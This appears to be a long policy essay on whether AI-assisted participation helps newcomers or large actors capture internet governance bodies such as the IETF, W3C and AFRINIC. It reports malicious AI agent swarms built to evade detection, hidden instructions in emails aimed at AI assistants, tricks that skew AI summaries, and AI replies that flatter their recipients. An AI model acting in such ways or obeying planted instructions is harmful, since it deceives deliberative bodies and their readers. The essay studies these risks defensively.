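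A shared summary works better because it need not grow with the number of messages. The British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Horton (2025) reports that it grouped them into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have reread them all. This kind of sorting is probably good enough for finding out what worries the public. It is riskier for a body that must answer every serious objection, because the software may file the one useful message in a hundred under a familiar theme.

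The extra reading is also hardest on people with little time. A volunteer who can spare five hours a week can read thirty messages at ten minutes each. If the mailing list grows to a hundred messages a week, reading them all takes nearly 17 hours. A company can give the job to an employee, but the volunteer has to skim or leave. Making messages easier to write can therefore increase the total time volunteers need to participate.

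Participation can surge without anyone acting in bad faith. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which a public service faced a surge in the number or complexity of requests, and officials or a reputable third party blamed AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. In almost every case, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The collection can't show how much of each surge AI caused, because it includes only cases that had been blamed on AI. Making requests easier can increase their number even without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

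### The price of getting in

Suppose one large actor has a budget of 100 and twenty small actors have 2 each. Each must first pay a fixed entry cost, which covers learning the subject, the procedures and enough English, and can spend the rest on contributions. If entry costs 3, none of the small actors can afford it and only the large actor contributes. If AI lowers the entry cost to 1, each small actor has 1 left to spend. Together the small actors then spend 20 on contributions and the large actor spends 99, so the small actors' share is about 17% of the total.

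The lower price raises the small actors' share of the work from zero to 17%, a real gain. They get nearly all the benefit, since a saving of 2 matters little to the large actor, which has 100 units of money. But the twenty small actors hold 40 of the 140 units, so they would supply only 29% of the work even if entry were free.

Newcomers also have to want to take part. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that members of a large group will often do nothing for their common interest, even when they all agree what it is, because each benefits whether or not they help, and one person's help rarely changes the result. A large firm with a political interest of its own doesn't have this problem, and Olson calls it a "group of one". Industries with few firms are in a similar position. He cites a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of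 which 153 had fewer than 20 members. The AFRINIC dispute fits this pattern, because one company could have lost more than six million addresses, while the damage from a paralysed registry was spread over some two thousand members.

Suppose a better policy would be worth 50 to each small actor, and one more contribution raises the chance of its adoption by one percentage point. The contribution is then worth 0.5 to the actor who makes it. If the entry cost is 1, a self-interested small actor will stay out even if it has the means to take part. It will join only if the cost falls below 0.5. AI might therefore bring in people who, by Olson's argument, would otherwise stay out. It won't bring in everyone, because people still have to notice that a decision concerns them. Voting in a registry election already takes much less effort than writing a policy proposal, yet few members vote.

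Large actors do not always work against small ones. In *collective action* (2008), a dictionary article summarising his theory, Olson describes a paradoxical "exploitation of the great by the small", in which whoever has most to gain pays for something that everybody else enjoys free. A company that pays ten engineers to write a useful standard is in this position. Olson still thought collective action as a whole had a "pro-establishment" effect, because established groups can more easily reward members who contribute and punish those who don't.

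### Buying voices

The result changes if the body counts how many participants support each side, because the large actor can then spend its money on invented people. Each one needs a believable name, a posting history, and messages that don't all sound alike. If each identity costs 10, a budget of 100 buys ten, which make up a third of the participants alongside twenty real people. If AI lowers the cost to 0.5, the same budget buys 200, or 91% of the participants.

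The small actors could also cheat by each spending its budget of 2 on four false identities, which would give their side 100 voices against 200. As identities get cheaper still, each side's share of the voices approaches its share of the money, which is 71% for the large actor. A count of participants would then mostly reflect how much money each side has, and anyone who refused to cheat would have almost no say.

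Requiring everyone to spend money or effort on a place can't work as a remedy by itself. John Douceur showed why in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which concerns computer networks with no central authority to verify identities. He proved that if an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant, any test that participant can pass will let the attacker in under ρ identities. In the example, the large actor has fifty times the budget of a small one. The body can't charge more than 2 for a place without excluding the small actors, and at a price of 2 the large actor can buy fifty places, which again gives it 71% of the voices.

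Douceur also proved two results that apply fairly directly to mailing lists:

- The test has to take place at the same moment for everybody. Otherwise an attacker can pass it under one name, then reuse the same resources under another. A physical meeting meets this condition, because nobody can sit in two chairs at once. On a mailing list, one person can answer for one account in the morning and for another in the afternoon.
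- Letting participants vouch for each other can make things worse. Once an attacker has enough accepted accounts to vouch for a newcomer, it can admit as many more as it likes.

He concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible under realistic conditions. An address registry can act as that authority for its own elections because it has contracts with its members. The IETF has nothing similar for its mailing lists.

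Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". AI mainly supplies the time and energy. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied tones, adjust to the replies they get and need little supervision. Schroeder and colleagues think one operator could run thousands of these agents. Current detection methods mostly look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so such a group could evade them.

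So far this is mostly a forecast. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. Past campaigns also had trouble reaching people. According to the 2025 article, 1% of users saw 70% of the content in Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. This is little reassurance for a standards group, because a few hundred false accounts, a negligible number on Twitter, would greatly outnumber the 30 people who took part in the IETF's 2025 adoption call on web encryption.

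### What the body counts

The table shows the small actors' share of influence in these examples, before and after AI lowers the costs.

| What decides the outcome | Small actors' share before | Small actors' share after |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work contributed (entry cost falls from 3 to 1) | 0% | 17% |
| Number of unverified voices (false identities fall from 10 to 0.5 each) | 67% | 9% |
| Number of verified voices | 95% | 95% |

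The same technology helps small actors under one rule and leaves them with almost no influence under another. The bottom row assumes that all twenty small actors take part in both periods. If the old entry cost had kept them out, their share would have risen from zero to 95%. Newcomers therefore gain most from cheaper participation in a body that knows who its participants are and gives each one vote.

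The table omits rough consensus because it does not give anyone a share. AI can help a small actor find and explain a good objection, but it can also help a large actor bury that objection among 200 other messages. The decision rule thus largely determines who gains, though less so when the people applying it get tired or start to guess who deserves a hearing.

### A second language

The barriers that keep people out of internet bodies are well documented. Discussion of address policy is overwhelmingly in English, as a post on APNIC's blog, *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), points out, and even proposals written in Spanish or Portuguese in Latin America often depend on translation to reach a wider audience. For *Influencing the Internet* (2022), Férdeline interviewed 25 experts on these institutions for the National Democratic Institute, an American nonprofit. He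 concluded that although the institutions' procedures are open, their culture is closed and favours people who are assertive and don't mind confrontation.

AI's effect on the language barrier is the subject of an unusual Internet-Draft from August 2026. Its two authors had clashed on an IETF list, where one described using AI to express his or her own ideas and the other called the result machine-written and stopped replying. They then wrote up the disagreement together. Farrell and Feng (2026), in *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions*, speak for the reader and the writer respectively. Chong Feng takes part in several working groups, is not a native English speaker, and works like this:

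1. An AI assistant scans the mailing lists and flags threads that may need a reply.
2. Feng reads the original messages.
3. Feng decides what to say, sometimes after asking the AI for the strongest argument on the other side.
4. The AI drafts the message in English.
5. Feng checks that the draft expresses the intended position, asks for changes, sometimes over several rounds, and sends the final version personally.

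Feng's main complaint about the drafts is that they hedge. The AI tends to balance two positions when Feng has chosen one.

Stephen Farrell, of Trinity College Dublin, says that many AI-assisted messages flatter the person they answer, use odd geometrical vocabulary and are very long, and that some arrive faster than anyone could have written them. It bothers him more that people who use AI don't seem to ask what others mean. He suspects that the tool picks the most likely reading of a message and treats it as certain. Since he can't tell whether he is talking to the sender, he thinks the only rational response is to treat such messages like spam. He stresses that this problem is separate from false identities, because it remains even when he knows the sender is a real engineer. He also accepts that translation could help many capable people take part.

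Feng and Farrell are describing different savings. Suppose that thinking an issue through takes two hours, and that writing the answer in English takes a native speaker half an hour and Feng two hours. If AI cuts the writing to fifteen minutes for both, each spends two and a quarter hours. This removes Feng's entire disadvantage but cuts Feng's total time by less than half. Someone who also lets the AI do the thinking can go from several hours to a few minutes. The people who put in the least thought therefore save the most time, and Farrell has to read messages from both kinds of sender without knowing which is which.

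The two authors still disagree about whether it would be good if AI-assisted messages stopped looking like AI. Readers would no longer skip Feng's messages on sight, but Farrell would lose the only signs he has of AI use. They agree that senders should be open about how they use AI. Their entire conclusion is "It's too early to say really."

AI can also help newcomers catch up. Nottingham has built a tool that lets a language model search the IETF's mailing lists, meeting transcripts and drafts. Someone who has taken part for twenty years already knows much of this history, so the tool is more useful to someone who joined last week. But a newcomer who depends on such tools is easier to mislead. Farrell and Feng warn that someone could hide instructions in a part of an email that the list's archive does not display but an AI assistant will read.

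Better English doesn't remove every barrier. Férdeline's interviewees mentioned self-appointed gatekeepers, chairs who share one another's outlook, and threats of legal action. Lack of money is another barrier, and he urged donors to fund participants for five years at a time, because grants usually last 12 to 18 months and political decisions take much longer. AI also doesn't help people who are offline. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide.

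### When good writing stops counting

Newcomers may lose something too, because an unknown engineer could once win attention with a careful draft. Nottingham worries that such effort is now weaker evidence, and economists have measured this change in the labour market, which gives the worry some support.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small programming jobs and write a short proposal with each bid. Before language models, a proposal clearly tailored to the job raised a worker's chances about as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models arrived, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted success.

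Galdin and Silbert then used the data from before the change to simulate a market in which proposals reveal nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, but *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers on such a platform gave cover letters less weight within six months of the introduction of an AI writing tool.

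Employers who can't judge a worker by a cover letter can fall back on the worker's record, although Galdin and Silbert found that visible characteristics, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Standards groups can similarly rely on a well-known name, a familiar employer or years on the list. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect the same on social media, where people faced with a flood of AI text may turn to verified accounts and existing celebrities, leaving ordinary users less visible. The chairs in the encryption dispute had already done this to some extent when they gave most weight to existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise.

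The most serious harm to newcomers may be that regulars stop trusting perfect English as a sign of quality, which can happen even if no company abuses the process. An engineer in Nairobi who can now write perfect English would then gain little from it. The loss should be smaller in technical groups than on a hiring site, since engineers can test a proposal by building it. It will be larger in policy debates, where there is often nothing to build.

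### Better models for those who can pay

The examples so far assume that everyone uses equally good AI. Suppose the twenty small actors already do 17% of the work at an entry cost of 1, and AI lowers that cost to 0.1. With equal tools, their share rises to 28%. If a better model lets the large actor get 1.9 times as much out of each unit of money, the small actors' share stays at 17%. If it gets five times as much, their share falls to 7%, and AI has left them worse off. Small actors who were shut out before AI can't lose in this way, because they had no share to begin with.

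Whether the real advantage is nearer 1.9 or 1 probably depends on the task. The best models are clearly very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the British public discussed political questions by text with an AI or a human. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale.

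Most of the AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the experimenters held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Mailing lists seldom impose limits like these. However, nobody has run the experiment on a working group, and engineers on an IETF list know far more about their subject than the participants did. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), and experts can check a claim before they believe it.

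Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasion contests could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, but an earlier study by some of the same researchers makes this look less likely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Extra training aimed at persuasion added more, raising a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. That training drew on more than 56,000 conversations, which a company can collect more easily than a volunteer can. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would be a handicap on a mailing list full of specialists.

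The gap between large actors and newcomers is likely to be wider in work that takes a lot of computing. A company could pay for AI agents to follow every working group at once, test each rival draft for flaws and prepare a reply to every objection. An engineer with an ordinary subscription could do this for one draft that matters to them, which is enough for many newcomers because they rarely want to influence everything. But someone on the IETF's list pointed out that AI tools could become "yet another barrier to participation", and was right to worry. If a working group comes to expect machine-checked proofs or hundreds of test runs with each proposal, taking part could again cost more than small actors can afford.

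### The four routes again

A well-resourced actor can try to capture a body by winning votes, supplying its labour, using money or lawsuits, or wearing out the opposition. AI changes the last tactic most. Wearing out a group of volunteers used to take salaried staff, but one person can now produce enough text to do it. Large actors have therefore lost an advantage, but this doesn't help the volunteers, since almost anyone can now wear them out.

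The effect on labour is more balanced. A lone engineer can edit a draft that once needed a small team, and a company with ten engineers can edit ten times as many. But groups still choose their chairs and editors largely on trust, which takes years of attendance to earn. AI has done little to shorten that time, so companies that can pay somebody to attend for a decade keep most of their advantage.

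AI's effect on votes depends on who may cast them. AI can create fake subscribers to an open mailing list, but not fake resource members of a registry, because a member needs a contract and a network. It could still help a campaigner write to every member in their own language to ask for a vote or a power of attorney. When turnout is near 5%, modestly better canvassing could decide a seat.

AI barely affects influence gained through money. Even an excellent language model would not have helped a charity outbid Ethos Capital for the .org registry, and making text easier to produce does not change what the NSA requires of companies that supply classified systems. Sponsorship, purchasing rules and takeovers work much as they did before AI, so a body that concentrates only on fake emails could miss them.

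Lawsuits are different because they consist largely of text. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study that found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share of American federal cases that people bring without a lawyer. They also warn about vexatious litigants, who file large numbers of meritless claims. Courts could handle these litigants one by one when each claim took work to prepare. Easier litigation gives small members a cheaper way to challenge a registry that mistreats them, but a registry like AFRINIC, which had trouble surviving one rich litigant, may also have to deal with many who have little money.

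## Which defences suit AI-assisted participation, and what does each cost?

As of December 2026, the IETF, the W3C and AFRINIC do not appear to have adopted binding rules on AI in their discussions. They had general rules of conduct, some advice and many proposals. The IETF's notice for its November plenary listed only the usual administrative and operational updates.

Some software projects have moved faster. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, announced in August that five teams behind the Rust programming language had adopted rules for people who submit AI-written code, report problems they found with a model, or quote a model in comments. Nelson complained that polished work no longer shows effort or understanding, that reviewers were already short of time, and that people were mechanically copying text to and from a model. But Nelson also listed uses that respected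 the community, such as translating messages that people had drafted in their own language. Ideally a defence would stop the copying and still allow the translation, but most available defences have trouble distinguishing the two.

### Disclosure

Brian Carpenter, a former IETF chair, made the simplest proposal in February 2026. Every Internet-Draft would include a yes-or-no statement of whether its authors had used AI, and people would add a line to their emails such as "AI contributed to this text". Carpenter (2026) compared this to the IETF's existing patent rule, under which participants declare the patents they know of and the group decides whether it minds. He thought the IETF could do little more than ask people to disclose their AI use.

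Christian Huitema (2026), another long-standing participant, had objected that nobody could define "AI-generated". One author refines a prompt until the result is acceptable, another asks a model to improve a draft, and a third types half a sentence and accepts the suggested ending. Carpenter's yes-or-no question avoids the definition, but soon nearly everyone may have to answer yes. Farrell and Feng record a comparison with cookie banners, which became so common that they stopped being useful.

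Lying is a bigger problem. John Levine predicted that the people with the worst drafts would lie. Suppose 100 AI-assisted messages arrive, half from people who thought the issue through first and half from people who didn't. If 80% of the careful senders label their messages and only 20% of the careless ones do, 40 of the 50 labelled messages will be careful, compared with 10 of the 50 unlabelled ones. A reader who skips labelled messages would then miss most of the careful ones. The post on APNIC's blog accepts that readers who avoid AI-assisted text may miss useful ideas, but still says the registries are probably overdue in formalising how people use these tools.

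One way to reduce this penalty is to exempt language help. *Principles and Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026), a personal proposal, does this in its August version. It would treat using AI for translation or grammar correction like using a spelling checker, while keeping authors responsible for everything in the document and barring them from listing an AI tool as an author. Carpenter left open whether authors should have to disclose that AI wrote a substantial part. Even with a disclosure rule, the guidelines would cover only the final text of an RFC, after a working group had already spent months reading the drafts.

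Huitema thought the IETF should say that its actual worry was copyright and plagiarism. Levine had described how engineers once legally recreated the basic software of the IBM PC without seeing the original, but nobody knows whether a model trained on a text counts as having seen it. This worry is a reasonable ground for asking draft authors about AI, but it has little to do with capture.

The W3C has put more weight on responsibility than on labels. In March 2026, its Advisory Board, an elected group that advises the staff, published *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work*. The board says that using a model is a personal choice and that the person who uses one is responsible for the result. It sees benefits in editing, writing tests and finding gaps in a standard. It suggests guardrails and warns of subtle errors, leaks of confidential material, and "second-hand burdening", its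 term for automated arguments that leave everyone else with more text and less meaning.

The W3C Advisory Board's statement on AI in standards work was its first public position statement, according to *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*. A sceptic and an enthusiast wrote it together, as the sceptic explains in hidde.blog's *LLMs in the standards process*, and it reflects what the board mostly agrees on. Neither the W3C nor its members have endorsed it. Personal responsibility constrains an engineer with a reputation to lose, but not somebody with twenty disposable email accounts.

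Disclosure therefore blocks none of the routes to capture, but it takes almost no effort and helps honest people deal with one another. Farrell and Feng also suggest that anyone should be able to ask a sender on the list how they used AI, as long as the question isn't an accusation. That seems more useful than a label, because the answer can show whether the sender worked as Feng does or copied and pasted.

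### Detection

In July 2026 a subscriber to ARIN's policy list suggested upgrading its spam filters to flag text that a model had probably written. Burns asked whether the list should count on detection improving faster than generation. He thought people could still recognise such text without a filter, and included an obviously AI-generated passage in one of his own messages as an example.

AI detectors are more likely to wrongly flag people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for an English test. On average the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written, and they made far fewer mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have improved since then, but a small error rate still matters on a list where people know one another. AFRINIC's list usually gets three messages a day,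 so a filter that wrongly flagged one human message in twenty would do so about once a week.

A perfect detector would have the same bias for a different reason. It would correctly flag every message Feng sends, because AI writes the English, but it would not show whether Feng had thought about the subject.

Steven Capell, who works on trade standards at the United Nations, proposed a better target in an April 2026 discussion on the W3C's credentials list, which Hameed (2026) quotes at length. He wanted the group to agree on a prompt for an automated moderator that would let AI-assisted text through if it found evidence of human assessment. When he tried this on several messages, it blocked the ones he would have blocked himself. He also offered to contribute to the running costs.

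Using a prompted model to filter messages would probably catch lazy posts, but not a determined organiser. If the prompt is public, anyone can run a message through it and have a model revise the text until it passes. If the prompt is secret, people whose messages disappear can't tell why. The filter might also reject a short, blunt email from a busy engineer.

Kyle Den Hartog, who has dealt with fake accounts at the browser company Brave, relies on his own email program, which had begun moving such threads to his spam folder. Filtering needs nobody's permission, but a chair must still answer an objection that some subscribers have filtered out, and those who did see it may reasonably think the group ignored it.

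### Proof that there is a person

A digital identity credential lets someone prove a fact about themselves, such as being a real person, with a secret key. In the same discussion, Den Hartog doubted that credentials would help, because a user can give the key to an AI agent. Device makers could prevent this by locking the key inside the phone or computer, but then a few operating system makers would control who can speak.

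He also had figures from Gitcoin, which distributes grants to open-source software and similar projects and which people attack for money. It combines more than 20 signals, including government IDs, biometrics and accounts at financial firms. From one funding round to the next, it cut the influence of fake participants by 60%. Attacks still succeed, partly because an organiser can pay real people with valid IDs to do as they are told. The later round gave out $1.8 million, far less than Cloud Innovation's address blocks at AFRINIC are worth.

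Proof of personhood raises the price of a voice to what a real person charges for one. In the earlier example, cheap false identities gave the large actor 91% of the voices. If it had to pay 5 for each real person instead, its budget of 100 would buy 20 voices, as many as the twenty small actors have together. That is a big improvement, but the price may not stay at 5 for long, because organisers will recruit wherever people are poorest.

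Checking that participants are real people also burdens honest ones. People without a suitable ID or a recent phone can't pass the check. An engineer who posts under a pseudonym because a government or employer would object has to trust whoever runs the check to protect their identity. A credential issuer could confirm to the list that a participant is a real person without revealing their name, but the issuer would then decide who counts as a person.

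For address policy, a registry could take a milder step and have its list software mark messages sent from a resource member's own email domain. Anyone could still post. The mark would help readers judge testimony by showing that someone who says a rule would break their network has some link to a network. Independent researchers and campaigners would lack the mark, so chairs would have to make sure their arguments still got answers.

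Farrell and Feng record the view that meetings, in person or online, and the IETF's slow pace make heavy reliance on AI easier to spot over time. Meeting in person is better evidence of who is speaking than a video call, because software can now imitate faces and voices. Marcus Engvall, another participant in the W3C discussion, expected valuable debate to move to settings that still take effort, such as group calls. He worried that this would exclude people who fit a mailing list around other commitments and contribute occasionally.

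Meetings also bring back the language barrier, since Feng's method of drafting and checking an email doesn't work in a live argument. Their timing is also inconvenient for most of the world. The IETF's November plenary ran from 02:00 to 04:00 UTC, which is 05:00 to 07:00 in Nairobi. Short calls at rotating times would be fairer, so long as the group still makes its decisions on the mailing list.

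### Moderation

The IETF approved a new moderation policy on 10 February 2026. In its summary, the IETF's steering group (IESG) promises people "kindness and grace, but not endless patience" (*Protocol Action*, 2026). The policy covers disruptive participation in all the IETF's public channels, limits what moderators may do, and creates a moderator team, which will write guidelines and help chairs apply them consistently.

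The policy's approval came three days after Nick Hilliard complained about AI-written emails, but the text was already in its seventeenth version, so it was hardly a response to him. Because the policy concerns behaviour, a moderator can act against a flood of messages without proving who or what wrote them. The moderation team's guidelines would be a natural place to answer the question Nottingham raised in July about models that post arguments to a list on their own.

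AFRINIC already had a sequence of penalties in its code of conduct, which doesn't mention AI:

1. After a first breach the subscriber gets a warning, which stays valid for up to 12 months.
2. After a second, a moderator reads each of the subscriber's messages before releasing it, for up to three months.
3. After a third, the subscriber loses access to the list for three months.
4. After a fourth, AFRINIC may remove the subscriber permanently.

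The working group's co-chairs enforce the code on the policy list. Warnings and removals are suited to dealing with one ill-tempered person. In July 2026 the co-chairs could have warned all 19 objectors without stopping any messages, and anyone removed under one address could return under another with a clean record.

The second step is still valuable because it cuts the number of readers. In the earlier example, fifty subscribers spent 167 hours reading twenty messages that took an hour to write with AI assistance. One moderator could read them in a little over three hours. That is still more time than the writer spent, but the other 49 subscribers are spared the reading. Lists could apply the same check to every new subscriber's first few messages. Newcomers' messages would then take longer to appear, which could be serious when a last call lasts two weeks, and newcomers would depend on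 the moderator's idea of a worthwhile contribution.

Posting limits avoid that judgement but are easy to get around. A limit of one message a day would have allowed the 19 objectors 304 messages during AFRINIC's sixteen-day last call, three times as many as they sent. A stricter limit would mainly hurt the proposal's author, who has to answer everyone from one account, while an organiser can open more.

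Incumbents can also use moderation against persistent critics. Bernstein had already accused the IETF of censorship when moderators held back his messages during the encryption dispute. Whether or not he was right, a body that tightens moderation needs someone other than the moderators to hear complaints about moderation.

### Shorter appeals

Appeals are a tempting target because a body can't simply ignore them. The IESG reminded participants in its *Statement on the Conflict Resolution and Appeals Processes* (2025) that the IETF's ordinary policies apply to appeals. In February 2026 the Internet Architecture Board set stricter rules for the appeals it hears (IAB, 2026). Each appeal must identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy, be in English, and make sense without opening links to outside websites. The board will not process "egregiously verbose" appeals. If it refuses a filing,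 it publishes the reason and gives the appellant at least 14 days to submit a better one.

The board doesn't mention AI, but a length limit is one of the few defences that still work when writing takes little effort, because it limits how much others have to read. It can't stop somebody from filing many short appeals. The board's limit also rests on an undefined phrase, which is easier to apply selectively than a fixed word count. People who write English badly may now need a model to meet the language rule, and then have to shorten its output to meet the length limit. Still, having to shorten a document within 14 days is a modest burden, and it helps everyone who has to read the result.

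### Agreeing on the problem first

The IETF's informal motto is "rough consensus and running code". Jon Peterson, whom Nottingham quotes, thinks that AI-assisted participation directly threatens both. Working code used to show that somebody had taken a proposal seriously, but the W3C's Advisory Board now recommends using AI models to produce demonstrations quickly.

Nottingham has asked whether the IETF should discount drafts until a group agrees on what people need the technology for. A long, polished draft would then give its author no early advantage. This could make it harder for companies to capture a group by supplying its labour, since Santos's early results suggest that adoption is the decisive stage for a draft.

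At AFRINIC, such a rule would have put the objectors' most reasonable question first, which was whether anyone in the region needed new rules for AS-SET names. It would also have moved the flood to an earlier and vaguer discussion, where it is harder to tell when someone has answered an objection. Companies that can send people to every meeting would have an advantage in defining the use cases. An engineer with a good solution to a problem the group hasn't noticed might never get a hearing, so the group would need a way to make exceptions.

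Other gates apply to people instead of proposals. Den Hartog described online forums for two cryptocurrencies, Polkadot and Zcash, where newcomers can post only in certain threads until they have built up a reputation. He warned that this silences newcomers who have something useful to say. It also does little to stop an organiser who can have a model make harmless comments for a year. Nottingham's gate on proposals looks better, because waiting doesn't help an organiser get past it.

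### Machines that read

AI can also reduce the time it takes to read everything. Nottingham's ietf-llm, a tool for searching the IETF's records, runs on a participant's own computer or on a shared server, or it can export the files to another AI tool. His sample questions include why a topic is so contentious and what objections a proposal is likely to meet. An engineer could use the answer to the second question to improve a proposal before anyone else has to read it.

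His companion project, ietf-skill, is a set of written instructions for models, which he describes as just his opinions at an early stage. Under these instructions, a model interpreting the record shouldn't treat agreement among the loudest participants as a decision, take an email domain as proof of who employs somebody, or present an unadopted draft as the IETF's position. A model drafting a contribution should write tersely, cite only real sources, disclose its involvement and avoid reopening settled questions. A human must send the text and be able to defend it. Farrell and Feng quote one person who similarly proposed that communities publish guidance for participants' AI agents, such as putting the main point first and checking claims before posting.

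These instructions exclude nobody and have very little downside. They should help well-meaning people whose tools write badly, but they won't affect people who want to flood a list, because those people won't install them.

Summaries are riskier because if a chair, or most of a group, relies on a model to report what people have argued, someone can influence the decision by misleading the model, without persuading anybody. They could use the hidden instructions that Farrell and Feng warn about, or submit a hundred rewordings of a weak objection, which may make it look like the main theme.

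Whoever runs the summary has even more power. One of Nottingham's sample questions asks a model to review a meeting and "characterise any bias by the chairs". A model given that prompt may find more bias than one asked whether the chairs ran the meeting well. A chair could also tilt a summary, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing the question or leaving out a thread. The W3C's Advisory Board is also concerned that automated minutes may attribute remarks to the wrong person or report them with a bias. The Board values manual note-taking partly because it makes a group reflect on how the room understood a discussion.

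A body that wants summaries could limit this power with a procedure like the following:

1. The chair publishes the question, the name of the model and the list of messages it read, with any hidden text removed.
2. The summary links each argument to the messages that made it.
3. Everyone who raised an objection has a few days to say, in a sentence or two, that the summary omitted or distorted it.
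4. The chair reads the original messages wherever somebody complains, and decides from those.

Each person would check a few lines about their own argument, which takes minutes, and they have good reason to do it carefully. Others could rerun the question with a different model and compare the answers. AFRINIC's co-chairs did something close to the second step when they grouped July's objections by theme in their ratification report.

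The procedure would still have drawbacks. The group would lose several days, and participants who don't check in time could find their objection missing from the record. Someone has to pay for a shared service, and a company that paid would have influence over the tool. People could also use false accounts to complain about every summary, so the chair would still have to read some of those accounts' messages. But a one-sentence complaint takes seconds to read, and it has to point to a message that the chair can check.

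## Who shapes the multistakeholder processes that already write rules for AI?

Companies that build AI already help write some of the rules they will have to follow. The European Union has left much of the detail of its AI law to a code of practice and technical standards. At the IETF, engineers and publishers are arguing over signals that websites could send to AI companies. An older nonprofit, founded by several technology companies, publishes voluntary guidance.

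### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but describes those duties only in outline. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Companies that follow the code have a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have to show that their own methods work as well.

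Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission started writing the Code in September 2024, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and their report relies partly on anonymous insiders. Google was right about the numbers, since the reported list of model providers had just over thirty companies on it, against about 350 other organisations.

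Those thirty companies had much better access. The experts met them in separate workshops, because the European Commission regarded model providers as the Code's "main addressees". Everyone else attended large online meetings where only those with a slot could speak. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and officials usually considered the top ten. According to participants, the organisers promised to share minutes of the provider workshops but never did. They also did not give out a full list of participants. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

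One argument for the separate workshops is that only the developers know how they test their models. The AI Act also lets the Commission invite providers to help draw up the Code, and gives everyone else a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require civil society to be included. But civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

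By then the text had changed a good deal. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second draft, from December 2024, with the third, from March 2025:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | On a list of other risks to consider |
| Data sets bought or taken from others | Providers check them for copyright problems | Providers make reasonable efforts to get adequate information |
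| Copyright infringement | A ban on infringing uses of the model | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had both asked for the first change, in confidential lobby papers that used identical wording. Many civil society groups wanted the opposite. They protested in a joint letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the third draft had also made it voluntary to take measures against child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images.

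This comes closer to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it than most disputes at internet bodies do. Critics can cite a standard that legislators wrote, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. The text moved away from that standard, and the lobby papers show that two companies wanted it to. The evidence that lobbying caused the change is weaker. The same definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and small, crude models can discriminate too. The drafters also reasoned, according to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, that developers cannot know everything others will build with a model, so the builders should answer for applications that infringe people's rights. The final version, published in July 2025, still leaves fundamental rights off the fixed list of systemic risks, but it requires developers to draw up their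 own list of further risks.

The companies did not draft the EU's AI Code of Practice and were outnumbered by more than ten to one, so neither control of the drafting nor numbers explains the concessions. The Commission wanted the largest developers to sign, because a voluntary code they ignored would have been an embarrassment, and the developers knew this. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accuses the Commission of showing the late text only to a few leading US companies, and those companies of threatening not to sign in order to weaken it. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could approve the Code as the official benchmark for everyone even if no company signed.

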